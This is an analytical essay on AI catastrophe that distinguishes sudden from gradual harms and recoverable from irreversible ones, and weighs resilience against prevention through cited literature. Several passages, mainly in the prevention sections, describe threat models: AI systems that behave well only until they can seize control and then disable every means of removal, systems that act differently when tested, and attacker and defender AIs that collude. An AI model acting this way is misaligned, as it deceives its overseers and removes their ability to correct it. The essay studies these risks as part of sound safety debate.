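# Sudden and irreversible AI catastrophes: why the difference matters for choosing between resilience and prevention

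## Speed of onset and recoverability are separate questions

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do large-scale harm in several ways, but people who agree on that still disagree about how to guard against it. Some want to prevent the worst events, while others would put more effort into helping society withstand and recover from them. The choice depends partly on how fast the harm arrives and whether people can recover from it. These two properties are easy to confuse because the disasters that come to mind first, such as a huge asteroid strike, would be both sudden and irreversible.

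Suppose a criminal group uses AI to find flaws in a country's banking software and shuts down the payment system overnight. Shops can't take cards and wages don't arrive. Engineers restore the systems from backups, the central bank lends to firms that have run out of cash, and nearly everything works again within a few weeks.

Now suppose there is no attack, but over thirty years companies, ministries and courts hand one decision after another to AI systems because the systems are cheaper and usually better at the job. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes such a path, which other writers call gradual disempowerment. Each transfer may be reasonable on its own, but together they weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions or change the arrangement. People might stay numerous and rich, and keep their formal authority. But if nobody can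 realistically take the decisions back, the loss is permanent, even though it happened gradually and without an obvious disaster.

Arguments about AI risk often answer one of these questions with evidence about the other. People cite the slow spread of AI through the economy as a reason to expect that mistakes will be fixable, or the speed of an AI-driven attack as a reason to think recovery would be impossible. Both inferences need a separate premise about recovery. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a conventional view on which the risks that could end humanity's prospects are abrupt, large-scale events, and objects that smaller harms could accumulate to the same result. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), covers several existential risks that emerge slowly, but the caption of an illustrative diagram omits them. It gives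 two possible futures: longer periods of potential catastrophic risk, or severe existential risks that emerge suddenly.

### Sudden, gradual, recoverable, irreversible

A harm is *sudden* when its main damage arrives faster than institutions can respond, whatever happens afterwards. It is *gradual* when it builds over years, so that people have time, in principle, to notice and act. Suddenness therefore depends on the responder's speed as well as the harm's. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mention an example in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. After the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a plunge in US share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, markets adopted new circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically. These can respond to a crash that lasts minutes, which is too fast for a human supervisor. An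 equally fast fall in prices would now be less sudden by this definition. Some harms, such as a wave of layoffs over eighteen months, don't fit clearly into either category.

A loss is *recoverable* if people still have a realistic way to restore what mattered, even at great cost, and *irreversible* if they don't. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a collapse could last for centuries while recovery stayed possible throughout, and that a failure to recover by some date doesn't prove the loss is permanent.

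This definition depends on the word "realistic". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) imagines a global dictatorship with a "narrow escape hatch", a chance of about 1% that somebody eventually overthrows it. If irreversible meant strictly impossible to undo, that regime wouldn't qualify. Nor would anything else, she notes, since a quantum fluctuation could in theory restore even an extinct humanity. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree until the realistic routes to recovery run out, and where that happens is partly a judgement call. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that a low estimated chance of recovery doesn't show that a collapse is irreversible, because the estimate describes our uncertainty and the outcome is whatever later happens. That is true, but a government deciding what to guard against has only the estimate to use.

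Labels such as "sudden" and "irreversible" mean little until we specify who suffers the loss, when we start measuring time, and what would count as recovery.

Whether a loss is recoverable depends on who suffers it. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) gives the example of a Nazi-style regime that lasts a decade. He counts it as endurable for humanity, which could eventually recover, but possibly terminal for many individuals and for the groups it persecutes. Similarly, a shop that went bankrupt in the second week of the payment attack may not recover even though the country does.

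Speed of onset is harder to measure because it depends on the starting point. If an intruder sits inside a power company's network for a year before switching anything off, the harm took a year counting from the break-in, but only minutes counting from the first blackout. To judge whether anyone could have responded, we should measure from the first sign somebody could have noticed to the main damage. For recoverability, the relevant date is the *point of no return*, the moment after which people can no longer stop or undo the process, and it may come well before the harm is visible. Greaves gives an example she calls "Secret lock-in", where *lock-in* means a state of affairs that maintains itself so strongly that later generations cannot change it. A dictatorship takes over the world and, thanks to powerful AI, can never fall, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else rationally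 goes on hoping for liberation. If they one day learn the truth, it may feel like a sudden catastrophe, but the loss became permanent when the regime took over.

Finally, whether a catastrophe is recoverable depends on what counts as recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki require only that a civilization regain enough capacity for a viable human future, not that it rebuild today's institutions or technologies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on how to handle AI systems that escape human control, adds a political standard. It treats speed of restoration as only one measure of a good recovery, alongside whether humanity keeps its strategic options and continuity of government. If a country got its power back within a week of an attack by handing the grid to an AI operator that nobody could later replace, it would have electricity again but would have lost control of the grid,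 possibly permanently.

The two questions give four combinations:

| | Recoverable | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | An AI-assisted cyberattack halts a country's payments overnight; engineers restore them within weeks. | A superintelligent system (one far abler than any human) with badly chosen goals kills everyone within days. |
| **Gradual** | Automation pushes up unemployment over a decade; governments adapt with taxes, public income and new kinds of work. | Institutions delegate decisions to AI over decades, until people have no realistic means of taking them back. |

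Each example assumes a particular outcome, and the same beginning could lead to either column. The automation case would move to the right-hand column if workers lost both their wages and whatever leverage they had to demand a remedy. Speed can affect the outcome, since a fast enough event may destroy the means of recovery, but this has to be shown case by case.

### Severity is a third question

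Neither label measures how bad a harm is. An AI agent that deletes the only copy of a family's photographs causes a sudden and irreversible harm, but a tiny one for the world at large. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) classifies harms by scope, from a single person to all future generations, and by severity, from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. On this grid, the destruction of one original Picasso is an almost imperceptible loss that spans generations, while an "ephemeral global tyranny" is a crushing but temporary harm to people everywhere.

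Single scales of severity tend to hide the distinction between speed and recoverability. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population and spreads widely, but still allows eventual recovery. They put a cyberattack that cripples a nation's financial systems or infrastructure at this level. The next level, existential, is defined by the absence of recovery and doesn't require more people to be affected. The scale therefore switches from measuring size to measuring permanence at the top. A permanent loss of human influence that killed nobody would rank above a war that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild.

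Some people would accept that ranking. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was much greater than between the first two, because only extinction removes all the history that could have followed. On that view, a catastrophe is severe mostly because it is permanent, which helps explain why the two ideas are hard to separate. Greaves notes that this view follows naturally from adding up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, but much less clearly from theories that give less weight to people who might never exist.

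### Catastrophe and existential catastrophe

A *catastrophe* is harm on a very large scale, whether or not recovery is possible. The term is used loosely. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who define a global catastrophic risk as one that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". This definition does not mention how quickly the damage occurs or whether it is permanent.

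An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Under Bostrom's 2002 definition, the bad outcome must either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines it more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and groups the possibilities by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a civilization stuck in a terrible form. Ord's definition doesn't include the word "permanent", but he adds it in the introduction, where he sets aside even new dark ages as outside the book's subject.

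Speed, by contrast, only distinguishes kinds of existential catastrophe. Bostrom includes both "bangs", relatively sudden disasters that end in extinction, and "whimpers", in which an advanced civilization drifts "gradually but irrevocably" away from nearly everything we value. Ord dates a slow catastrophe by its point of no return. In passages on climate change that Convergence Analysis quotes, he allows that this century could be the time of the catastrophe even if the worst damage came much later. Kasirzadeh is therefore a little unfair to Ord when she cites his remark that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history" as support for the view that such catastrophes are abrupt, because a decisive moment can pass unnoticed during a slow process. She has better support for saying that discussions emphasize abrupt catastrophes, since Convergence Analysis also finds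 that they typically focus on discrete events that look catastrophic.

Greaves complicates the matter of permanence. She would define an existential catastrophe by how much expected value it removes, where expected value means the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. In one version, an event C qualifies if

E[V] − E[V | C] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X])

Here V is value, X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction, perhaps 50% or 90%. C must reduce value by at least that fraction of the amount that immediate extinction would. (Greaves leans towards a variant that counts only the loss C would cause. Otherwise the day people discovered the secret lock-in would itself qualify, because it was such bad news.) The inequality has no term for how long C takes to unfold or for whether the damage is permanent. Greaves illustrates the second point with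 a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people who live in torment, then dies, after which life returns to normal. With enough victims, this case passes the test. She suggests that one might add a condition of permanence to exclude it, since the cases people really worry about all make the whole future worse. None of the three definitions requires speed, whereas permanence is explicit in Bostrom's, intended by Ord and, for Greaves, a reasonable addition.

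### Prevention, response and two kinds of resilience

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides defences against extinction into three layers. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe strikes. Response lowers the chance that it grows into a severe global one. Resilience lowers the chance that a severe global catastrophe kills everyone or rules out a long-term recovery. If a terrorist group had an engineered virus, work against extremism might stop the release, and quarantines and vaccines might contain an outbreak. If both failed, humanity's survival would depend on scattered populations, some of them isolated for months at a time or with years of stored food. The paper says that the boundaries between the layers aren't crisp, and it covers only extinction, not other permanent losses.

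A piece of arithmetic from Sienicki and Sienicki shows what that leaves out. In simplified notation, the total probability of an existential outcome is

p × (1 − Q) + r

where p is the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe caused by AI, Q is the chance of avoiding every permanent endpoint once one has happened, and r is the chance of reaching a permanent endpoint with no such catastrophe along the way. Prevention and response both lower p, since each can keep harm from reaching that scale. Resilience, in the sense of the third layer, raises Q. The slow, permanent loss of influence sits in r, which can stay exactly where it was while both of the others improve.

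Prevention is also broader than *nonproliferation*, the form of it that limits who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Someone can oppose nonproliferation and still favour other ways of stopping harm before it starts.

"Resilience" is more confusing because it has two senses. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use it narrowly, to mean surviving a catastrophe that is already under way worldwide. Studies of refuges use it in a similar sense. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which regions could best withstand nuclear war, pandemics, large cyberattacks and other global shocks, found none resilient to all of them, though Australia did well across the widest range. It also found that protecting against a disaster's immediate impact can compete with protecting against its longer-term consequences.

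Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience much more broadly. They adopt the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens' definition, the capacity of a system to deal with harm, and include what people do beforehand to prepare for it. Their examples include early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and a free press. They also want to make harm less likely once a shock has occurred. For instance, thieves who steal a powerful model will have less to attack if defenders have already patched their software. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues would classify much of this as response and some of it as prevention.

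Used without a qualifier, resilience is best understood in the broad sense, as the capacity to withstand, limit and recover from harm, including preparations for doing so. The claim that resilience is no help against extinction nearly contradicts itself in the narrow sense, where resilience means keeping a catastrophe from becoming extinction. In the broad sense, it is a claim about whether preparation could work against a particular threat, and it needs evidence.

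## The case for resilience

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic AI risks. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did, which would leave people time to find and correct mistakes. They also think governments will do more good by strengthening potential targets of attack, such as hospital software, than by controlling who can obtain powerful models. They present this as a worldview and a median forecast, and exclude military AI from it.

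The general argument is much older, and its earlier versions are clearer about when resilience is the wrong choice.

### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky developed the case for resilience during American disputes over nuclear power and industrial chemicals. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* after the Three Mile Island reactor accident, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the idea that nobody should try anything new without a guarantee against error. He argued that people find out what is dangerous by trying things, so a society that allows no errors stops learning. He still wanted governments to guard in advance against the most likely or most dangerous threats and deal with the rest as they came, because leaving everything to resilience would overload people's capacity to respond. For energy, he recommended a variety of sources and said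 he would limit nuclear power if it seemed likely to dominate the industry.

Wildavsky's 1988 book *Searching for Safety* made this a general theory. Anticipation means that a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers. Resilience means coping with unexpected dangers once they appear, and learning to recover. Short's 1990 review essay, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, sets out when Wildavsky preferred each. Anticipation is better only if people can predict what will happen and know what to do about it. If they can foresee a danger but have no reliable remedy, or have a remedy but can't tell when they will need it, Wildavsky still wanted more resilience and less anticipation, because badly aimed precautions can do harm and use up resources that would have made people safer elsewhere. His chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience* sets a stricter condition for anticipation, which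 is that people must know what will happen, when, how and how much, and then act on it.

Resilience has requirements too. In an article for the economics website Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky say that resilience needs experience of harm to learn from and a large stock of general resources, including wealth, knowledge and working organizations.

All these conditions concern what people know and what resources they have, not whether anyone can undo the damage. That omission matters a great deal if a mistake leaves nobody able to learn from it. It matters less for workplace accidents or chemicals that cause cancer, which supplied many of Wildavsky's examples, because a society can learn from those mistakes even when the victims can't recover. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but Short thought he gave this too little weight, because damage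 to the biosphere might be approaching a threshold beyond which recovery was impossible. Short also complained that Wildavsky paid little attention to who suffers from other people's errors.

Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, explained more exactly why trial and error works badly for some hazards. An error may affect the whole planet, do irreversible damage, or go unnoticed for decades. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT, for example, took about twenty-five years to accumulate. Yet when Morone and Woodhouse studied how American regulators handled five hazards, including nuclear power and toxic chemicals, they found no catastrophes and a more sensible process than they had expected. At their best, officials limited the possible damage in advance, erred on the side of caution, and tested for dangers before experience revealed them.

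The wider evidence for preferring resilience is thin. Boin, Comfort and Demchak (2010), in *The Rise of Resilience*, say that Wildavsky's book won much praise but inspired little empirical work. Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, compared resilience with conventional risk analysis for the threats where people have sometimes favoured resilience and found the two about equally suitable, so uncertainty about a threat isn't enough to settle the choice.

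### How AI became a case for resilience

*Resilience* (Marchant and Stevens, 2017) applies Wildavsky's approach to emerging technologies and describes four tools. Two of them, risk analysis and precaution, work before any harm occurs. In risk analysis, regulators estimate a danger and reduce it to an acceptable level. Under precaution, they hold a technology back until somebody shows that it is safe. The other two work after harm occurs. Liability makes those responsible pay, and resilience limits and repairs the damage. People can prepare resilience measures in advance, but they use them once something has gone wrong. For an electricity company facing a storm, resilience means that fewer homes lose power and those that do get it back sooner.

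Marchant and Stevens think governments should combine precaution and resilience. They would rely mainly on precaution when scientists modify a flu virus to make it more contagious, because an escape could be catastrophic and irreversible. For AI, they would rely mainly on resilience, in the form of monitoring and "kill switches" that can disable a harmful system. They dismiss the fear that a superintelligent AI might destroy humanity as too "diffuse and distant" to justify giving up AI's benefits.

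So they judge the virus by whether we could recover from it, but AI by how far off the danger is. A distant danger can still be irreversible. By "distant" they may partly mean "improbable", and a low enough probability could justify treating AI differently. But they also say that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely risks are serious and irreversible. By that rule, AI should be treated like the virus as soon as such a risk looked likely.

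### Slow adoption and four groups of measures

Narayanan and Kapoor adopt Marchant and Stevens' definition of resilience and argue in more detail that there should be time to use it. They say that new AI methods may arrive quickly, but companies still have to build products from them, and people have to change how they work. Electricity brought little gain in productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines.

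Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a medical software company, made a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move carefully. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI systems that take instructions absurdly literally would fail in some minor job long before anybody trusted them with an important one. Because harm comes mainly from using AI, faster research wouldn't by itself bring faster damage. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, disputes this claim.

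They regard several kinds of resilience measures as "no regret" policies, worth having whether or not superintelligence arrives. Some protect the foundations of democratic society, such as a free press and fair labour markets. Others build the capacity to understand and govern AI, through research on risks, transparency rules for developers, technical expertise in government and cooperation between countries. More direct defences include early-warning systems, compulsory incident reports, legal protection for researchers, and incentives for defenders to use AI themselves.

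The remaining measures are more of a gamble. They include promoting competition, releasing models openly, making AI widely available for defence, and dividing oversight among several regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing them cautiously for now and improving governments' readiness to change course. They decline to weigh the gamble by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability, because they think nobody has good grounds for the probabilities.

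### The objections to nonproliferation

Some of their objections to nonproliferation are practical. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so a government trying to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to watch more and more people. Criminals would ignore licensing rules. If the restrictions did work, a few companies would supply everyone, and a flaw in one model would become a flaw in every product built on it. In the 2000s, attackers wrote one worm after another for Microsoft Windows, exploiting the fact that so many computers ran the same software. Restrictions would also leave only researchers inside the few companies with the access that safety research needs.

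Kapoor and Narayanan develop the point in a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson agrees with them that AI will affect jobs slowly, but thinks its dangers justify extraordinary government action. They answer that nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear controls are somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Even those controls have required decades of diplomacy and occasionally military confrontation. AI has no equivalent chokepoint, they say, and adversaries can match leading models within months. They add that one discovery that made training much cheaper could cause nonproliferation to fail, and the damage would be greater if nobody had invested in other defences.

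The paper's comparison with uranium is a little hasty, because AI developers need advanced chips, whose export the United States already restricts. Its better point is that chip controls do little about capabilities that anyone can already get from open-weight models or paid services. By the paper's estimate, these capabilities are at most a few months behind the frontier.

A delay of a few months may still be useful. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that testing models before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. The value of the delay depends on what defenders can finish in that time. Three months might be enough to patch a browser but not to replace a hospital's ageing computers. If the harm is irreversible, a delay that ends before the defences are ready only postpones it.

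They also worry that enforcement would expand the state's power. To keep capabilities scarce, a government would need continuing authority over which models companies may release, and perhaps over what researchers may publish. The next powerful technology would bring demands for more authority. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteed access to private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later officials undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

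In this case, the government misjudged a technology, but the mistake was recoverable. They also trace part of the growth of FBI surveillance to the terrorism that followed the invention of dynamite. Prevention may therefore be hard to reverse too, since a state may not give up the powers it acquires.

### Attackers need not wait

In their 2026 reply, Kapoor and Narayanan base their case about misuse on the balance between offence and defence, meaning whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, rather than on slow adoption. They note that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to rearrange itself around AI. They say they had already kept the two arguments apart in 2025, and in that year's essay they did locate the main defences against misuse outside the model. But they also wrote that risks arise mainly from deployment, so the speed of research wasn't directly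 relevant. Readers could easily have taken slow adoption as a reassurance about attacks as well.

Advocates of resilience draw their main evidence from computer security. Worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, did billions of dollars of damage, and for a while fifteen-year-olds could knock leading shopping sites and search engines offline. Companies solved these problems without restricting access to computers. They paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at distributing fixes. Automated bug-finding tools are a similar case. "Fuzzers", which bombard a program with unusual inputs until it fails, have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, but defenders gained more than attackers, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

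This is good evidence that defenders can adapt to a sudden improvement in attack. But it concerns recoverable harm, since engineers could clean the infected machines and prepare better for the next attack. Adapting also depends on fixing software flaws as fast as they are found. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies are badly defended, and call Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find software flaws with AI, important but insufficient.

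Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attacker who has information from an AI must still procure materials, get access to specialized equipment and acquire practical skills that are hard to pick up from text. Governments can therefore have suppliers screen orders for synthetic biology products, track dangerous materials, and use AI to judge how risky new compounds are. They can also ask trusted experts to attempt something dangerous with AI's help, to find gaps in their defenses.

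These measures look sensible, and would also work against attackers who had never used AI. But they all apply before anyone releases a pathogen, and none would help a society recover from an engineered pandemic. In this report's terms they are prevention, applied at a later stage than the model itself. So where the harm might be irreversible, even the resilience programme depends on preventing it.

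### When slowness helps

The case for resilience depends on premises about time and recoverability. The premises about time are that adoption takes decades, that errors show up while the stakes are still low, and that defenders get some warning of new methods of attack. The premises about recoverability are that defences can contain the damage, that enough of society keeps working to carry out repairs, and that the repairs restore what mattered. The history of electricity supports only the premises about time, and the history of computer worms supports the premises about recoverability for only one kind of harm.

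Time is useful only if people notice the harm while they can still undo it. Let N be the year in which they notice, R the number of years they need to respond, and P the year of the point of no return. They succeed if

N + R < P

Suppose people notice the problem in year 12, need ten years to respond, and reach the point of no return in year 20. Their response comes two years too late. If the whole process ran at half the speed, they would notice in year 24 and have sixteen years to respond before the point of no return in year 40, so slow adoption would save them. But slowing down doesn't help if the first clear sign comes after the point of no return. If that sign originally came in year 22, halving the speed would move it to year 44, still four years too late.

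Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples show how much correcting a harm depends on noticing it. When a self-driving car injures someone, the harm is fairly easy to trace to the product. Cruise, which had expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. By contrast, researchers still disagree about what harm social media's recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. A gradual transfer of decisions to AI would probably be more like social media than self-driving cars.

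The best reply from advocates of resilience is that it doesn't mean waiting for harm. They want governments to treat gathering evidence as a goal in its own right and to monitor how people use AI and how it fails, which would help people notice problems earlier. A free press and several competing centres of power would help preserve the ability to correct mistakes, which would delay the point at which harm becomes irreversible. Advocates can also argue that nonproliferation would concentrate control over AI, which could itself be hard to reverse. On this view, resilience is partly a way of preventing irreversible loss.

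They also doubt that the slow harms would be irreversible. In discussing Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks, they call harms such as mass surveillance and democratic backsliding "extremely serious" but unlikely to be existential. They give little direct argument for this, so the support has to come from their account of future work, in which a growing number of people specify what AI should do and oversee it, while businesses avoid poorly controlled AI because its errors are expensive. That would limit the use of systems that fail, but it would do much less to stop companies and ministries from handing decisions to systems that work well, which they would keep doing until they could no longer take those decisions back.

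Staying ready to change course would help if governments knew what to watch for. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest tracking how fast people adopt new AI applications. That would show if their timetable was wrong, but not if people were slowly losing control of AI while adoption kept to the timetable. A legislature could repeal some of their measures, such as transparency rules, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

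Changing course would also take a capable government. Kapoor and Narayanan write that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US federal government "isn't exactly well known for being competent" at such tasks. They see this as a reason to repair ordinary policymaking, and warn that governments that fail to do so may have to fall back on nonproliferation anyway, at a higher cost and with less effect.

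## The case for prevention when there is no second chance

Resilience requires survivors who can learn from a mistake and repair the damage. In 2002, Bostrom based the case for prevention on disasters that might leave nobody able to do this. Wars, epidemics, earthquakes and reactor accidents have happened many times, and people learned to manage them by trial and error. Nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe this way, so governments would have to foresee the threat and pay for prevention before anyone had seen the harm. Ord makes the same argument in *The Precipice*.

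One difficulty, which Bostrom accepts, is that governments would sometimes pay to prevent things that were never going to happen. Before the first atomic test, some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it couldn't have, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk at the time, because people can only act on what they know. In 2013, he compared this to a cave that may or may not contain a hungry lion. A traveller who can't tell has a reason to stay out even if the cave is empty.

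He also argued that humanity's long survival is little evidence that new technologies are safe. People have lived with asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so these probably won't kill everyone in the next hundred. There is no such record for machines that nobody has built yet. A low calculated risk may not be very reassuring either. If analysts put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but the chance that they have made a serious mistake is one in a thousand, most of the danger may come from the possibility that they are wrong.

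### Testing an AI before it is dangerous

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute apply this reasoning to AI alignment in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*. Alignment means giving an AI system the goals its developers intend. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers have to align a system before it can kill everyone or resist correction, and that the alignment has to hold once it can. But developers can test safely only before then, while the system has no realistic chance of taking over. They compare this to making a colleague, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he should rule the country. Bob may behave well because the townspeople can still beat him up.

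Developers could test a weaker AI by trying to trick it into believing that it could seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system that falls for the trick is different from one that has found a real opportunity. Developers could also study a system's internal workings and predict what it would do, but they would be relying on a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable, which nobody could have tested on an AI able to seize power. Newton's physics made excellent predictions for centuries, and small anomalies, such as an oddity in Mercury's orbit, were the only signs that it would fail near the speed of light.

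These comparisons are good reasons for doubt, but we can't infer from them how likely alignment is to fail. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt when they understand their subject well. They think AI researchers are nowhere near that level of understanding.

Having "only one try" doesn't have to mean that everything will happen very quickly, though readers often take it that way. Yudkowsky (2026) tries to separate the two ideas in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). One of his examples is Viking 1, a lander that had worked on Mars for six years when engineers sent it a software update for its battery in 1982. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, which destroyed the engineers' built-in way to correct mistakes from Earth, and they never regained contact.

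Another of Yudkowsky's examples, the fall of France in 1940, works less well because his argument depends on failures that no outside force could reverse. France spent years building the Maginot Line, and the German army went through the Ardennes forest instead. The French couldn't go back and extend their defences, but the Allies liberated the country four years later.

### The argument in steps

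The whole argument has five premises and a conclusion. The label after each step shows what it concerns.

1. Developers may build AI systems that could kill everyone or take permanent control if they tried. (Capability)
2. If a system did so, nobody would have a realistic way to restore what was lost. (Irreversibility)
3. People can't use trial and error on a failure that leaves nobody able to try again. (Irreversibility)
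4. Tests on weaker systems may not show how a system will behave once it could succeed. (Evidence)
5. AI capabilities may rise so fast that people have little time to study weaker systems or prepare defences. (Speed)
6. Developers should therefore not build such systems until they have strong grounds, established in advance, for expecting them to be safe. (Conclusion)

The conclusion still follows from the other premises if capabilities rise slowly and premise 5 is false. Suppose that over forty years, each generation of AI is a little more capable than the last and runs a little more of the power grid, the laboratories and the armed forces. In year thirty-five, AI systems become able to seize control for the first time, and they do so and disable every means of removing them. The extra decades would have given researchers more to study, which might have weakened premise 4. But if the systems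 had behaved well only because they couldn't yet win, thirty-five years of good behaviour would have been poor evidence of what they would do once they could.

Suppose AI capabilities leap overnight, and by morning an AI system has corrupted the records of every hospital in a country. Patients die, but engineers isolate the system within a day, restore the records from offline copies within a month, and change how hospitals connect to such software. Premise 5 is true in this case, but premise 2 is false, so the argument fails. The deaths are irreversible for the patients and their families, and may well justify prevention. But the government can still compare the cost of prevention with the cost of better backups, and correct its policy if it gets the balance wrong.

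### Where advocates lean on speed

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, is mostly about speed. The group expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, with each advance accelerating the next. Progress could be dangerously fast without a sudden jump, they write, just as the face of Mount Everest is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

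They also think that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users of AI, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast it is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve a tool for predicting sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. Another study found that use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In the group's scenario, the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces.

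If all this is right, Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable is wrong, but that doesn't mean mistakes would be irreversible. The reply nevertheless ends with a warning about a world in which people get "exactly one chance" to deal with the biggest risk.

The AI Futures Project makes an argument about irreversibility in a passage on computer security. People defending a network against ordinary criminals can assume that the criminals won't overthrow the legal system and that their own spam filter isn't plotting against them. Neither assumption is safe against a superintelligent opponent. If the attackers' and defenders' AI systems both have the wrong goals, they might make a deal with each other, and spending more on defensive AI wouldn't help. People would then have lost the courts and tools they needed for recovery, whether the loss took a weekend or twenty years.

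The group gives this argument too little space, given that it would hold even if their forecast were wrong. They do say that a crisis fifty or a hundred years away would still justify preparation, but a reader who rejects their timetable could easily think that the case for prevention fails too.

Yudkowsky and Soares can be misread in a similar way, because their argument doesn't need an overnight change but their book's illustrative story includes one. In the story, an AI called Sable becomes dangerous after a sixteen-hour run on 200,000 specialized chips. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, objected in the discussion of his post *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that he doesn't expect an alignment method to work one day and fail completely after such a run. That may be a good objection to the story.

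### Releasing a model's weights

A step can be irreversible without causing immediate harm. Suppose a company publishes the weights, or parameters, of a capable AI model and thousands of people download them. The company can no longer withdraw the model or correct every copy, and anyone with a copy can retrain it to remove its safeguards. If researchers find two years later that the model is dangerously good at designing pathogens, the company cannot undo the release. If the company had kept the weights secure on its own servers, it could have switched the model off.

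Bostrom described a similar problem with published research. Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally made a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. They published the work, and Bostrom found it hard to see how anyone could contain such information, however dangerous.

But a step can be irreversible without causing irreversible harm. The mousepox research has been public since 2001 and has not led to a human epidemic. After a company releases a model, other people can still strengthen the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The release contributes to an irreversible catastrophe only if it enables harm from which people can't recover. Either way, the company can't withdraw the model, so any response has to rely on other measures.

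The AI Futures Project disputes the idea that spreading AI widely makes it easier for governments to respond to surprises. They compare it to tightening sanctions on terrorist groups, which a government could do more quickly with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Having many separate systems limits the damage from any one flaw, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but it makes it harder to apply a correction to all of them. The AI Futures Project still doesn't recommend banning open models while leaving corporate AI alone, because they expect the leading companies' systems to become dangerous long before open ones do.

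### The value of waiting

Economists developed a way to calculate when it is worth delaying an irreversible choice. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered whether to preserve or develop natural land. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), Henry considered a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. A government that preserves a forest this year can still build on it next year, when it may know more about what the forest is worth, but it loses that choice if it builds now. The extra value of keeping the choice open is called option value, or quasi-option value. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their average values make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

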